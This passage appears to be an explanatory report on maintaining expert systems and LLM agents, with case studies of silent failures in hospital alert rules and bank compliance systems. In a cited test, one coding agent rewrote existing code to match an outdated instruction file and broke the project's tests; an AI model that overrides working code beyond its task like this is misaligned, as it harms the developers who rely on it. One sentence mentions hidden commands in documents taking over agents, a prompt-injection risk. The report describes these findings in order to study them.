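This would probably help because fewer pairs of rules could interfere with each other. If any two of XCON's 6,200 rules could interfere, there would be about 19 million pairs to consider. Dividing the rules into 100 equal modules that had no effect on each other would reduce that to about 190,000. The real gain must have been smaller, because R1 had always grouped its rules by subtask and modules are rarely so independent.

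Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, so they could judge the language's potential to make maintenance easier but could not measure how much work it saved over the following years.

A better programming language could make each update easier, but Digital's products would still change just as often. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50 percent of R1's product knowledge changed each year. They saw rates almost as high for some of the telephone equipment that their own program, PROSE, configured at AT&T. PROSE stored most of its knowledge as structured product descriptions and automatically caught many contradictions before anyone used a new version. Its developers believed this made maintenance much easier, but they gave no measurements.

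Other departments decided when a product would change, so the developers still could not control the timing of updates. Until somebody updated PROSE, salespeople could not use it to order a new feature. The developers also could not work out every rule from how the equipment fitted together, because some rules existed only for marketing reasons.

### A thyroid program with similar trouble

GARVAN-ES1, a much smaller expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, also became hard to maintain. It added comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) cites a 1986 assessment that counted it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use.

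The thyroid diagnosis program entered routine use in 1984. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and interpreted about 6,000 results a year. The thyroid doesn't change the way Digital's product line did, so more of the difficulty of maintaining this program probably came from the rules themselves than was the case at Digital.

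Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, trace GARVAN-ES1's problems to how experts explain their decisions. Experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and each justification depends on the situation in which someone asks for it. The justification is accurate and adequate there, but a knowledge engineer takes it out of that situation by turning it into a general rule.

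One remedy, called ripple-down rules, ties each correction to the mistake that prompted it. In the strict version, an expert who sees a wrong diagnosis adds an exception to the rule that produced it, and nobody edits or deletes old rules.

In an example from Gaines and Compton, one rule gave diagnosis 11 to patients with low thyroid hormone readings and a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. A new patient matched this rule but should have had diagnosis 15. The expert looked at a list of differences between this patient and the earlier one who had prompted the rule. The new patient was recorded as sick and the earlier one as not sick, so the expert added an exception to the rule for sick patients. The exception could affect only patients who would otherwise have got their diagnosis from that rule, so the expert did not have to check any others.

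After the developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way, it had about 550 simpler rules. They could add about ten rules an hour, compared with about two a day before, which is forty times as fast over an eight-hour day. Another team might have gained less, because these developers had invented the method and could draw on an existing system and its old cases.

With ripple-down rules, engineers may have to enter the same exception more than once. In the cable program, for example, an engineer would have to add the X9 exception to both the general rule and the rule for the processor's cabinet, because each exception applies only to the rule it is added to. Richards acknowledges that the original form of ripple-down rules becomes very redundant when a program has to give several conclusions about each case.

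Ripple-down rules were also easier to use for diagnosis than for configuration. A program can reach a diagnosis in a single pass through its rules, but R1 repeated its matching cycle many times for each order. Compton and colleagues regard such cycles as a major source of maintenance problems, but they thought configuration seemed to need one because the parts of a solution depend on each other. At the time, they had only proposed a way to use their method for such tasks. Richards includes configuration among the problems that later versions of ripple-down rules could handle.

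### What Digital got for its money

Digital had tried several times to automate configuration with conventional programs and failed each time. The employees who did the work by hand had become a bottleneck. In the 1979 test, the experts already thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. By the mid-1980s, Polit considered XCON an integral part of manufacturing.

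R1 never stopped making mistakes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of teaching notes, gives figures of 80,000 orders by 1986 and 95 to 98 percent accuracy. If that accuracy had applied throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders would have contained an error. McDermott worried in 1981 that R1's supporters expected the program to be finished one day, when they should have seen it as an expert: "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." He was also unsure whether a large corporation would be emotionally ready to give much responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

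Digital did so anyway and went on to build related systems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) recounts the lessons its specialists had learned over a decade.

According to the Middlesex University notes, XCON saved Digital about $25 million a year. This rough estimate may not subtract the cost of maintaining the system, but $25 million would have paid for 250 maintainers if each cost Digital $100,000 a year.

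## How much upkeep do LLM agents in companies need?

LLM agents need regular upkeep, but the work differs from what Digital's engineers did. Adding a rule can take minutes, because the rule is a sentence in English. Testing each change, removing old versions of a policy and replacing models that the AI developer withdraws all take longer.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey figures cover the 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot, though not everyone answered every question.

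- 68 percent of the agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five (60 answers).
- 14 of the 20 interviewed teams, or 70 percent, used a ready-made model without training it further.
- People wrote the prompt, the text that instructs the model, by hand for 79 percent of the agents, often with some help from an LLM (53 answers).
- 74 percent of the systems relied on people to judge the agent's output, more than used any automated method (31 answers).

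Several of these choices reduce upkeep. Teams told the interviewers they avoided training their own version of a model partly because they would have to retrain it whenever the underlying model changed. Most also gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks. But 15 of the 20 teams had no standard set of test cases with expected answers, and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use. These teams could change an agent quickly but might be slow to notice that a change had made it worse.

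The hypothetical invoice agent would have been bolder than most of these systems, because it pays without anyone's approval.

These figures are from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which developers have since replaced several times. The limit on steps is probably the most likely to have changed. Many participants also came from the researchers' professional networks, so skilled teams may be overrepresented in the sample.

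### How many companies have dropped their agents?

Large companies have expanded their use of agents since then. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in some part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 percent.

Many large organisations have also cut back on agents. PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026) reports on a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders, published in June 2026. Nearly half of the organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused their agents after operating costs began to exceed the value produced, and only 7 percent had an established return on their investment. However, delaying an agent doesn't mean abandoning it, and operating costs can include the AI developer's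 fees as well as upkeep.

An S&P Global survey found that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17 percent the year before, according to People Managing People's *End of AI Theater*. The survey covered AI projects in general, not just LLM agents.

Other figures are predictions. *AI Agent Fallout*, a news article, reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. The article also cites a Gartner poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it covered how much their organisations had invested, not what they had cancelled. Channel Dive reports a survey of 500 American technology executives in which more than half said their companies were somewhat likely to shut down a pilot for poor performance within the year.

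None of these surveys followed a fixed list of agents over several years, as Gill did with expert systems. Few agents are old enough for anyone to calculate a five-year survival rate.

### Instructions that keep growing

The best measurements of upkeep come from coding agents, which write and edit software. Developers keep instructions for these agents in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. The files are stored with the code in a repository, which records every saved change, called a commit.

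Studies disagree on what share of such files people edit after creating them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them in open-source projects and found that developers had changed between 59 and 67 percent, depending on the coding tool. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found a share of about 42 percent among 6,145 configuration files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a share of 26 percent in 441 repositories belonging to 27 companies.

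Some of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked only at each project's main instruction file, while the company study also included settings, reusable commands and descriptions of specialised agents, which may need fewer changes. Many of the files were also young; in the study of 6,145 files, the median age was four months.

After developers edited a main instruction file, the next edit typically followed within one to three days. This interval is a poor guide to how often the average file changes, because files that nobody edits have no intervals to count. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in when changes happened. There is therefore no good figure for agents to compare with the finding that half of XCON's rules changed every year.

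An instruction file that nobody edits may be neglected or may still be correct. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects with those projects' code. They estimated that only 2.2 percent of the references to folders and files were wrong. When moved code made a reference outdated, developers fixed it 61 percent of the time, usually in the same commit.

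Rules about how the code should be organised were less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the existing code broke 33 (18 percent) when they were written, and it kept breaking nearly all of those. A payment policy is more like one of these rules than like a folder's location, because staff may already be making unrecorded exceptions.

Instruction files also tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, with a net gain of 4.7 per commit outside wholesale rewrites. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in a commit that removed at least three-quarters of the file. After such a rewrite, the files grew faster than before.

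Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why an instruction is there. Someone who knows the reason can check whether it still applies, but anyone else has to experiment. Removing one instruction at a time is not enough, because two instructions may cover the same requirement, and each will seem unnecessary as long as the other is present. The median file had 39 instructions, which can be kept or dropped in about 550 billion combinations.

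In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that somebody deletes an instruction halves about every three commits, in proportion to e^(−0.222a), where a is the instruction's age in commits. Because these chances add up to a finite total, some instructions stay for good unless somebody rewrites the whole file. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5 percent do. A company that adds four instructions a month would keep about three of them, so its file would grow by roughly 36 instructions a year even if the agent's job stayed the same.

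Recording the reason for each instruction may help keep unnecessary instructions from accumulating. In one experiment, an LLM revised another LLM's instructions over 51 rounds and ended up with more than three times as many as necessary. When the first LLM could attach a comment explaining each instruction, which the second LLM never saw, the excess was only 1.4 percent and the results were equally good. However, the tasks were small, needing only about two instructions each in a related test, so the benefit for a file of 39 instructions is less certain.

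Developers seldom document their changes to prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) analysed 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories and found that only 21.9 percent were documented in the commit message. It also found that changes could introduce logical inconsistencies.

McDermott's group had an advantage when they pruned R1 in 1980, because they had built it and probably still knew what most of the rules were for.

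### One payment policy in five places

A business policy usually appears in more than one document. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles supplier invoices. For one decision it may need a process diagram, the procurement policy, an operating procedure, software documentation, a subsidiary's own instructions and records of past exceptions. If the company lowers the acceptable mismatch between an invoice and an order from €250 to €100, every agent that uses this threshold needs the new figure.

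The invented company's agent currently sends every short delivery to the clerk. Suppose the company decides that, for goods delivered from 1 March, the agent should pay for whatever has arrived. For the order of twelve chairs of which ten came, it should now pay $1,950. The staff have to make five changes:

| Place | Old content | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Send short deliveries to the clerk | Pay for the goods received |
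| Purchasing manual | The same rule in different words | Add the new rule and its starting date |
| Memory | A note that this supplier's short deliveries go to the clerk | Correct or delete the note |
| Payment tool | Accepts only the full invoice amount | Accept part payments and record the balance |
| Test cases | Ten of twelve chairs: send to the clerk | Ten of twelve chairs: pay $1,950 |

If the staff miss the note in memory, the agent has a new general rule and an old note that looks like an exception for one supplier. It may keep sending the chair invoices to the clerk while paying everyone else correctly. If they miss the test case, the agent will fail the test because it is following the new policy, and an engineer might put the old rule back in the instructions to make it pass. If the staff get each of the five changes right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent,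 they will get all five right only 59 percent of the time.

They also cannot delete the old rule, because it still applies to goods delivered in February. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks for testing agents, includes this kind of problem. For example, an expired insurance policy may still cover an incident from before it expired.

When rules conflicted in the invented cable program, an engineer could at least use the interpreter's fixed priorities to work out which one would apply. An LLM has no such priorities, and when the texts it is given conflict, the outcome can depend on where each one appears.

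*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a test of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on 40 small programming projects. In each project, the instruction file specified an outdated convention and the existing code used a newer one. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

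Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a hidden command in a document cannot take over the agent. If they are right, an old line in the invoice agent's instructions would probably override a corrected manual that the agent looks up with a tool.

In the experiment, adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence over the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. The invoice company could likewise give its purchasing manual precedence, but only if somebody keeps the manual correct. The instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the experiment does not show what effect the sentence would have when the file is correct and the code is outdated.

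Outdated policies have also caused trouble in live use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an agent that checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but a person had to approve the new policy before it entered the agent's document store, a step meant to keep out bad documents. Internal auditors noticed that the agent was still applying the extra check while the approval was pending.

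Changing an agent's tools can take a lot of work. In the same deployment, the developers needed every tool call to carry a case number so that they could trace the agent's actions. They had to modify all the existing tools and retest each one.

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) measured how updates affect customer-support agents. LLMs built the agents from the records of invented companies, then updated them as policies changed. One company, an airline, had more than 10,000 documents and chats. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on tickets involving a changed rule than on tickets involving a new one. The gap was 3 to 7 points when the LLM had condensed the documents into notes or prompts and rewritten these at each update.

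A few old versions of the rules did little harm. But with six or more, the success rate on airline tickets fell from about seven in ten to one in three, even though the agent had all the current rules it needed. Tickets whose rules had changed that often may also have been harder, so the old versions may not explain the whole drop.

Missing rules caused more trouble. In one test, the researchers removed the clause that named the team responsible for a certain type of request. The agents should have left the team blank or handed the request to a person. Instead, agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket by sending it to a team mentioned only in a retired note. Old notes may therefore do the most damage where no current rule covers the same case.

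### When the AI developer withdraws the model

A company that rents its model also has to replace it when the AI developer retires it. Digital could keep using the same interpreter for as long as it liked, but requests to a retired model fail after its shutdown date.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public repositories for commits that moved software off retired models, and estimated that 82 percent came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40 percent of a sample of these late changes as repairs and 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown. Companies with paying customers might act sooner than the owners of public repositories, although popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones.

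Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of the changes came late, compared with 13 percent when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building agents. Leaving that service required rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, and the extra work may also have encouraged people to plan ahead.

The code changes were usually small. Programs that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines, and those with tools or agents needed 63 lines across five files. But only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned testing whether the new model worked as well as the old one.

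For the software company Verint, such testing was the main part of the job. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced the model in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has more than a dozen products that use LLMs, and it has had to do this roughly every 12 months.

The team compared 11 candidate models with the old model on 451 test questions. An LLM graded the answers, and three people graded 146 of them by hand to measure how often the LLM was wrong. Two candidates could not reliably produce the required output format. No finalist could both process files and run in every region, so Verint chose two replacements. The old prompt worked surprisingly well with new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it.

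Verint's system only answers questions. To test a new model for the invoice agent, the company would also need simulated orders, deliveries and payments, so that the agent could make mistakes without spending real money.

An average score may not be enough to decide whether an upgrade is safe. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive GPT models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. Some upgrades raised the average score, by up to 7.3 percentage points, but these upgrades also gave reliably worse results on up to 8.3 percent of the questions. A new model could therefore handle most invoices better and still do worse on those in a foreign currency.

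Testing on this scale takes 45,000 responses per model. The invoice company could use fewer, but it would need enough invoices of each important type and would have to run each one several times because the model's output varies. The company can reuse most of these tests at the next upgrade. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the developers of Tursio, an LLM application, built a permanent set of tests because they repeatedly moved between OpenAI's models.

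Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents. This gives them more time, but only until the old model's shutdown date.

### Which costs have fallen?

Writing the knowledge down has become much easier. Digital's maintainers had to learn R1's rule language first, while anyone in the accounts department can edit a sentence in the invoice agent's instructions. LLMs can also do some of this work, as the builders did in the airline test. Condensing the airline's documents into linked notes cost more up front, but it made each ticket cheaper to handle, and the savings covered the extra cost after about 80 tickets. If the same held for invoices, a company with 1,000 a week would recover the cost within half a day.

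Finding contradictions may also become easier. In the sentence they added to the coding agents' instructions, Xu and Wu also asked for a list of inconsistencies between documentation and code, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. An engineer who searched for "short delivery" might miss a paragraph about "incomplete shipments", but an LLM would probably recognise that both phrases refer to the same subject.

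Testing remains expensive. In all three settings that Devanathan and colleagues created, most failures happened when the agent already had the rule it needed. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent will apply a policy just because the text is correct. Running the test cases costs little, but somebody who understands purchasing has to decide the right answer for each one, and decide again when the policy changes. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling such data.

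Agents also need an owner, because somebody has to decide which document is in force and which exceptions are deliberate. The company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied suggest that the owner is often one person. Repositories with no more than basic instructions and settings had an average of only 1.0 to 1.5 contributors to their AI configuration. If that person leaves, the company may have nobody who knows why the instructions are there, much as some companies in Gill's survey lost the developers of their expert systems.

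## How did rule-based systems fail without anyone noticing?

In the best-documented silent failures of rule-based systems, somebody changed a code or list that a rule depended on, and the rule then produced nothing. Records from the 1980s rarely measured such failures. For example, Digital's figures for R1 in regular use came from problem reports, so they left out any mistake the assembly plants missed.

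Better evidence comes from clinical decision support, the software in hospital record systems that warns or advises clinicians. It descends directly from the medical expert systems and still usually works by IF-THEN rules. An alert "fires" when a patient's record matches the conditions of its rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 3,125 different alerts, which fired 51 million times in the first half of 2023. More than 90 percent of those firings were passive messages or never appeared on a screen.

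Even in hospitals, research on silent failure is fairly recent. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found only two earlier reports of such faults, both more than 20 years old.

### A thyroid test for heart patients

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often makes the thyroid underactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly test for TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Its record system had a rule for this:

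IF
- the patient has been taking amiodarone for at least a year
- the patient has had no TSH test in the last year

THEN suggest a TSH test.

The rule identified amiodarone by the record system's internal code for the drug, which was 40. In November 2009 somebody changed the code to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the alert continued to fire for them. New patients got code 7099, which the rule did not recognise. This made no difference for the first year because the rule only applied to patients who had taken the drug for a year. After that, the firing rate slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and patients with the new code replaced them.

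The hospital found the fault by chance in February 2013. Adam Wright, one of the researchers, was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products and picked this alert as an example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year and had never had a TSH test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

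During those years the alert fired 23,519 times. Based on its normal rate, Wright and colleagues estimated that it should have fired 33,293 times, so about 29 percent of the expected alerts were missing. The number of patients who missed a test was probably far smaller than the number of missing alerts, because one patient could trigger the alert several times and some doctors would have ordered the test without a reminder.

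### Three more faults at the same hospital

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired over the years. One graph looked wrong immediately. An alert that suggested a blood lead test for two-year-olds had suddenly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the same alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

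The cause was hard to find. The hospital's knowledge engineers were supposed to write down every change to a rule, but their log showed no change to this one since 2006. An automatic log did show edits, but a software fault prevented the team from working out their order or dates. The team finally restored old backup tapes and found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on the patient's sex and on smoking, without filling in which values should match. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire.

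The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. In that case, anyone who tested the change would have tested the other rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording it, so the fault was already gone when the researchers discovered it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. During a software upgrade, programmers tidied up the reminder code, which they did not expect to affect how it worked. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. In the other case, an external drug-classification service restarted and stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. The hospital's system then suggested antiplatelet drugs for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one.

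| Alert | What went wrong | Effect | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | About 9,800 alerts missing | Over 3 years | A demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two blank conditions | About 176,700 missing | 850 days | Graphs of past firings |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | About 859,000 extra | A few days | Users complained |
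| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Faulty external service | About 69,600 extra | 19 days | Users complained |

The faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while those that produced extra alerts lasted for days or weeks. Four cases at one hospital are a small sample, and a sudden flood of alerts is easier to notice than the slow decline of the amiodarone alert. But the lead alert stopped completely, and still no one noticed the fault until a researcher saw it on a graph.

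### How common are these malfunctions?

The team surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software, to find out whether other hospitals had similar trouble. Of the 29 who responded, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year. Eighteen said software upgrades had contributed to malfunctions, and 18 said the same of changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not confident at all.

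The sample was small and not representative. Officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to answer, which would make the figures too high. However, officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about. Users had told 24 of them about malfunctions, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on alert performance. Because users are much less likely to report an alert that does not appear, the survey probably missed many silent failures.

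A later paper, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* by Wright, Ai and colleagues, analysed a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American hospitals and health systems. The cases came from 92 interviews at five of the sites, an online form, and searches of alert records for unusual patterns.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| A good design entered incorrectly, such as a wrong age limit | 14 |
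| A mistake in the design itself | 11 |
| A new code, drug or term that nobody added to the rule | 10 |
| A fault in the record software | 10 |
| A problem when moving rules between systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| A change in the values a rule receives, such as kilograms instead of pounds | 6 |
| A faulty external service | 4 |
| A message that did not match the rule | 3 |
| A rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
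| A change to a component that several rules shared | 1 |

In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had never worked properly in live use. In the other 31, it worked at first and broke later, often long before anyone noticed. One seasonal flu vaccination alert failed in two separate years because the employee who was supposed to switch it on was on leave.

Eighteen of the malfunctions stopped an alert from firing when it should have, and 33 made one fire when it should not have. These counts probably understate the share of missing alerts, because users had reported 37 of the 68 cases.

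### Codes that somebody else controls

The amiodarone rule was correct when its author wrote it, but the author did not control the drug codes. In many hospitals, the pharmacy maintains the list of drugs and the laboratory the list of tests. Both have good reasons to change their lists, and Wright and colleagues found that organisations frequently had problems when nobody updated the rules to match.

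Whether the failure is silent depends on where the code appears in the rule. In the thyroid rule, the drug code selects patients for the alert, and the test code excludes those who no longer need it. If the pharmacy changes the drug code, the alert silently disappears. If the laboratory changes the test code, the rule cannot find patients' earlier tests, so the alert keeps appearing and doctors complain. One laboratory caused this problem when it adopted a new version of the test and changed the code from TSH to TSH3.

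A list that updates itself avoids some of these failures but can cause others. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a system did not properly distinguish between forms of a drug, such as tablets and eye drops. In one, an alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. The hospital had defined the list of these drugs by ingredient, so the list automatically included all products containing varenicline, whatever their form.

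In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, it also joined the list of stop-smoking drugs. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes, even though they were taking nothing to help them quit. One of the researchers checked the list after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

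Several organisations had the same problem with timolol eye drops, a treatment for glaucoma. Timolol is a beta-blocker, so patients who used the drops did not trigger alerts that recommended a beta-blocker for heart disease. The false alerts in the series were easier to find than the missing ones. Three were found through comments that clinicians typed when dismissing them, including "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

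### A missing alert looks like a patient who needs none

A clinician can question a wrong alert, but when an alert fails to appear, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who doesn't need one.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, and a certain alert should appear for 2 percent of them. Even if the rule works perfectly, the doctor will see no such alert on about two days out of three, and none in about 13 percent of five-day weeks. If the alert then appears 29 percent less often, the average falls from 2 a week to 1.4. An individual doctor is unlikely to notice that. The change would show up in the hospital's total for that alert, but only if somebody was tracking it.

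Users can fail to notice even when alerts stop completely. One hospital in the 68-case collection used an external service to check whether orders for scans were appropriate. When the connection failed, alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero for four days, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor that tracked the number of alerts detected the problem.

A search for malfunctions can miss the same failures that users miss. Al Wahsh and colleagues started with the alerts that Mayo Clinic staff had dismissed most often. They found that an alert about infection precautions had increased sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask. Nobody had changed the alert's rule. This search could not have found an alert that had stopped firing, because staff would have had nothing to dismiss.

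The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had a failure of this kind on a much larger scale. In October 2020 it began introducing a new record system, one site at a time. Hospitals still using the old system kept their existing safety checks, which compared each new prescription with the patient's other drugs and allergies. If a patient had been to a site with the new system, the checks relied on data from that site.

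According to the VA inspector general's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a software error attached the wrong drug identifier to some mail-order prescriptions as they went from the new system to a shared database. The old checks still ran, but sometimes on the wrong drugs. Tests before launch had focused on whether the data reached the database and had not verified its accuracy when the older hospitals used it.

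A wrong identifier could cause a false warning or a missing one. On 31 March 2023 a clinician received an alert about two drugs that do not interact, and staff traced it to the fault that day. The fault had existed for more than two years. About 120,000 patients had incorrect data, and about 67,000 of them had received both care and prescriptions at hospitals with the old system.

The contractor corrected the software within a week, but the fix applied only to new prescriptions. Staff also found other errors in the drug and allergy data, and the VA eventually classed about 250,000 patients as at risk. When its inspector general reported in March 2024, the VA still did not know how many of them had been harmed. In May 2025, the inspector general closed the recommendation to review the affected patients.

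### How silent failure differs from brittleness

Rule bases are brittle at the edge of what their rules cover, as with the hypothetical multiplexer that needed no panel. The patients who lost their thyroid alert were ordinary patients on a common drug, far from that edge. The rule would have handled them correctly if they had started treatment a few years earlier.

The two problems need different remedies. An expert can make a system less brittle by adding rules for unusual cases, but a specialist who reviewed the amiodarone rule would have found nothing wrong with its medical content. Harder tests before launch would not have helped either, because the code changed later. The hospital needed to repeat an easy test after that change, using a newly created test patient. A test patient from before November 2009 would still have had code 40, so the alert would have appeared as normal.

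One medical centre had an alert to monitor blood levels of the drug carbamazepine, using a rule that listed the known brands. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the centre added it to the drug database but not to the rule, so the alert never covered it. An analyst found the gap after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for Tegretol-XR, an older brand that doctors had switched from.

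### Two banks

Well-documented cases outside medicine are scarce, probably because few companies have to publish their mistakes. Two of the clearest come from banks that regulators had penalised.

In May 2012, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them immediately. The law required the bank to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. The bank set up an automatic process that searched for the machines' two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and generated a report for each large deposit. It tested the process at launch and confirmed that it worked.

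That November, the bank introduced a third code, 5000, for some of the deposits to remove an error message that customers saw online. Nobody added the code to the reporting process. Over nearly three years, the bank failed to report 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million on time, according to the agreed facts published with Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

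These were about 95 percent of the large cash deposits made through the machines. But they made up only 2.3 percent of all the reports of this type that the bank filed for the period, so its overall total would have looked almost normal. AUSTRAC, not the bank, found the gap. In August 2015 the bank sent it a separate report about a suspicious customer, which mentioned two large deposits, and AUSTRAC could not find the matching transaction reports.

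The bank also had a fault like the blank conditions in the lead alert. In October 2012, an error in merging data from two systems left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. The rules for detecting suspicious transactions depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they did not work as intended on these accounts. The bank noticed the error in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to fill in the missing entries. It agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty for these and other failures.

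Starling Bank, in Britain, screened individual customers against the government's sanctions list using a setting that was wrong from the start. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that from July 2017 the system compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

Between July 2022 and the end of January 2023, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. The bank was not tracking the number of alerts, and with so few names to match, having none might have seemed plausible. An internal review found the fault. After correcting the setting, the bank screened its 3.5 million customers again and had about 48,000 alerts to investigate.

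## What makes an LLM agent get worse without anyone noticing?

An LLM agent can get worse without anyone noticing when something it depends on changes but its work still looks normal. The change may be in its tools, its data, its memory, the policies it should follow, the model, the computers that run the model, the mix of cases it receives, or the automated grader that scores its work. When the drug code behind the amiodarone alert changed, the rule produced no alerts for new patients. An agent facing a similar change may produce a plausible result that hides the fault, or it may detect the change and report it.

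### Tools, data formats and policies

Many changes to a tool do little harm, because the model gets the tool's current description with each task. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered the tools in 300 test tasks for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Renaming or reordering a tool's inputs lowered the success rate by 0.7 percentage points (two tasks), and rewording the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points (four tasks). Adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7 points, because the model sometimes chose the wrong one. By this measure, the invoice company would risk more by adding a second search tool for archived orders than by renaming a field.

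Success rates fall much further when tools fail often. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a 40 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or an outdated value, up to a limit per task. Success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task type, by up to 46.7 points. The test was deliberately severe, so it does not show how much a single changed tool would lower success rates.

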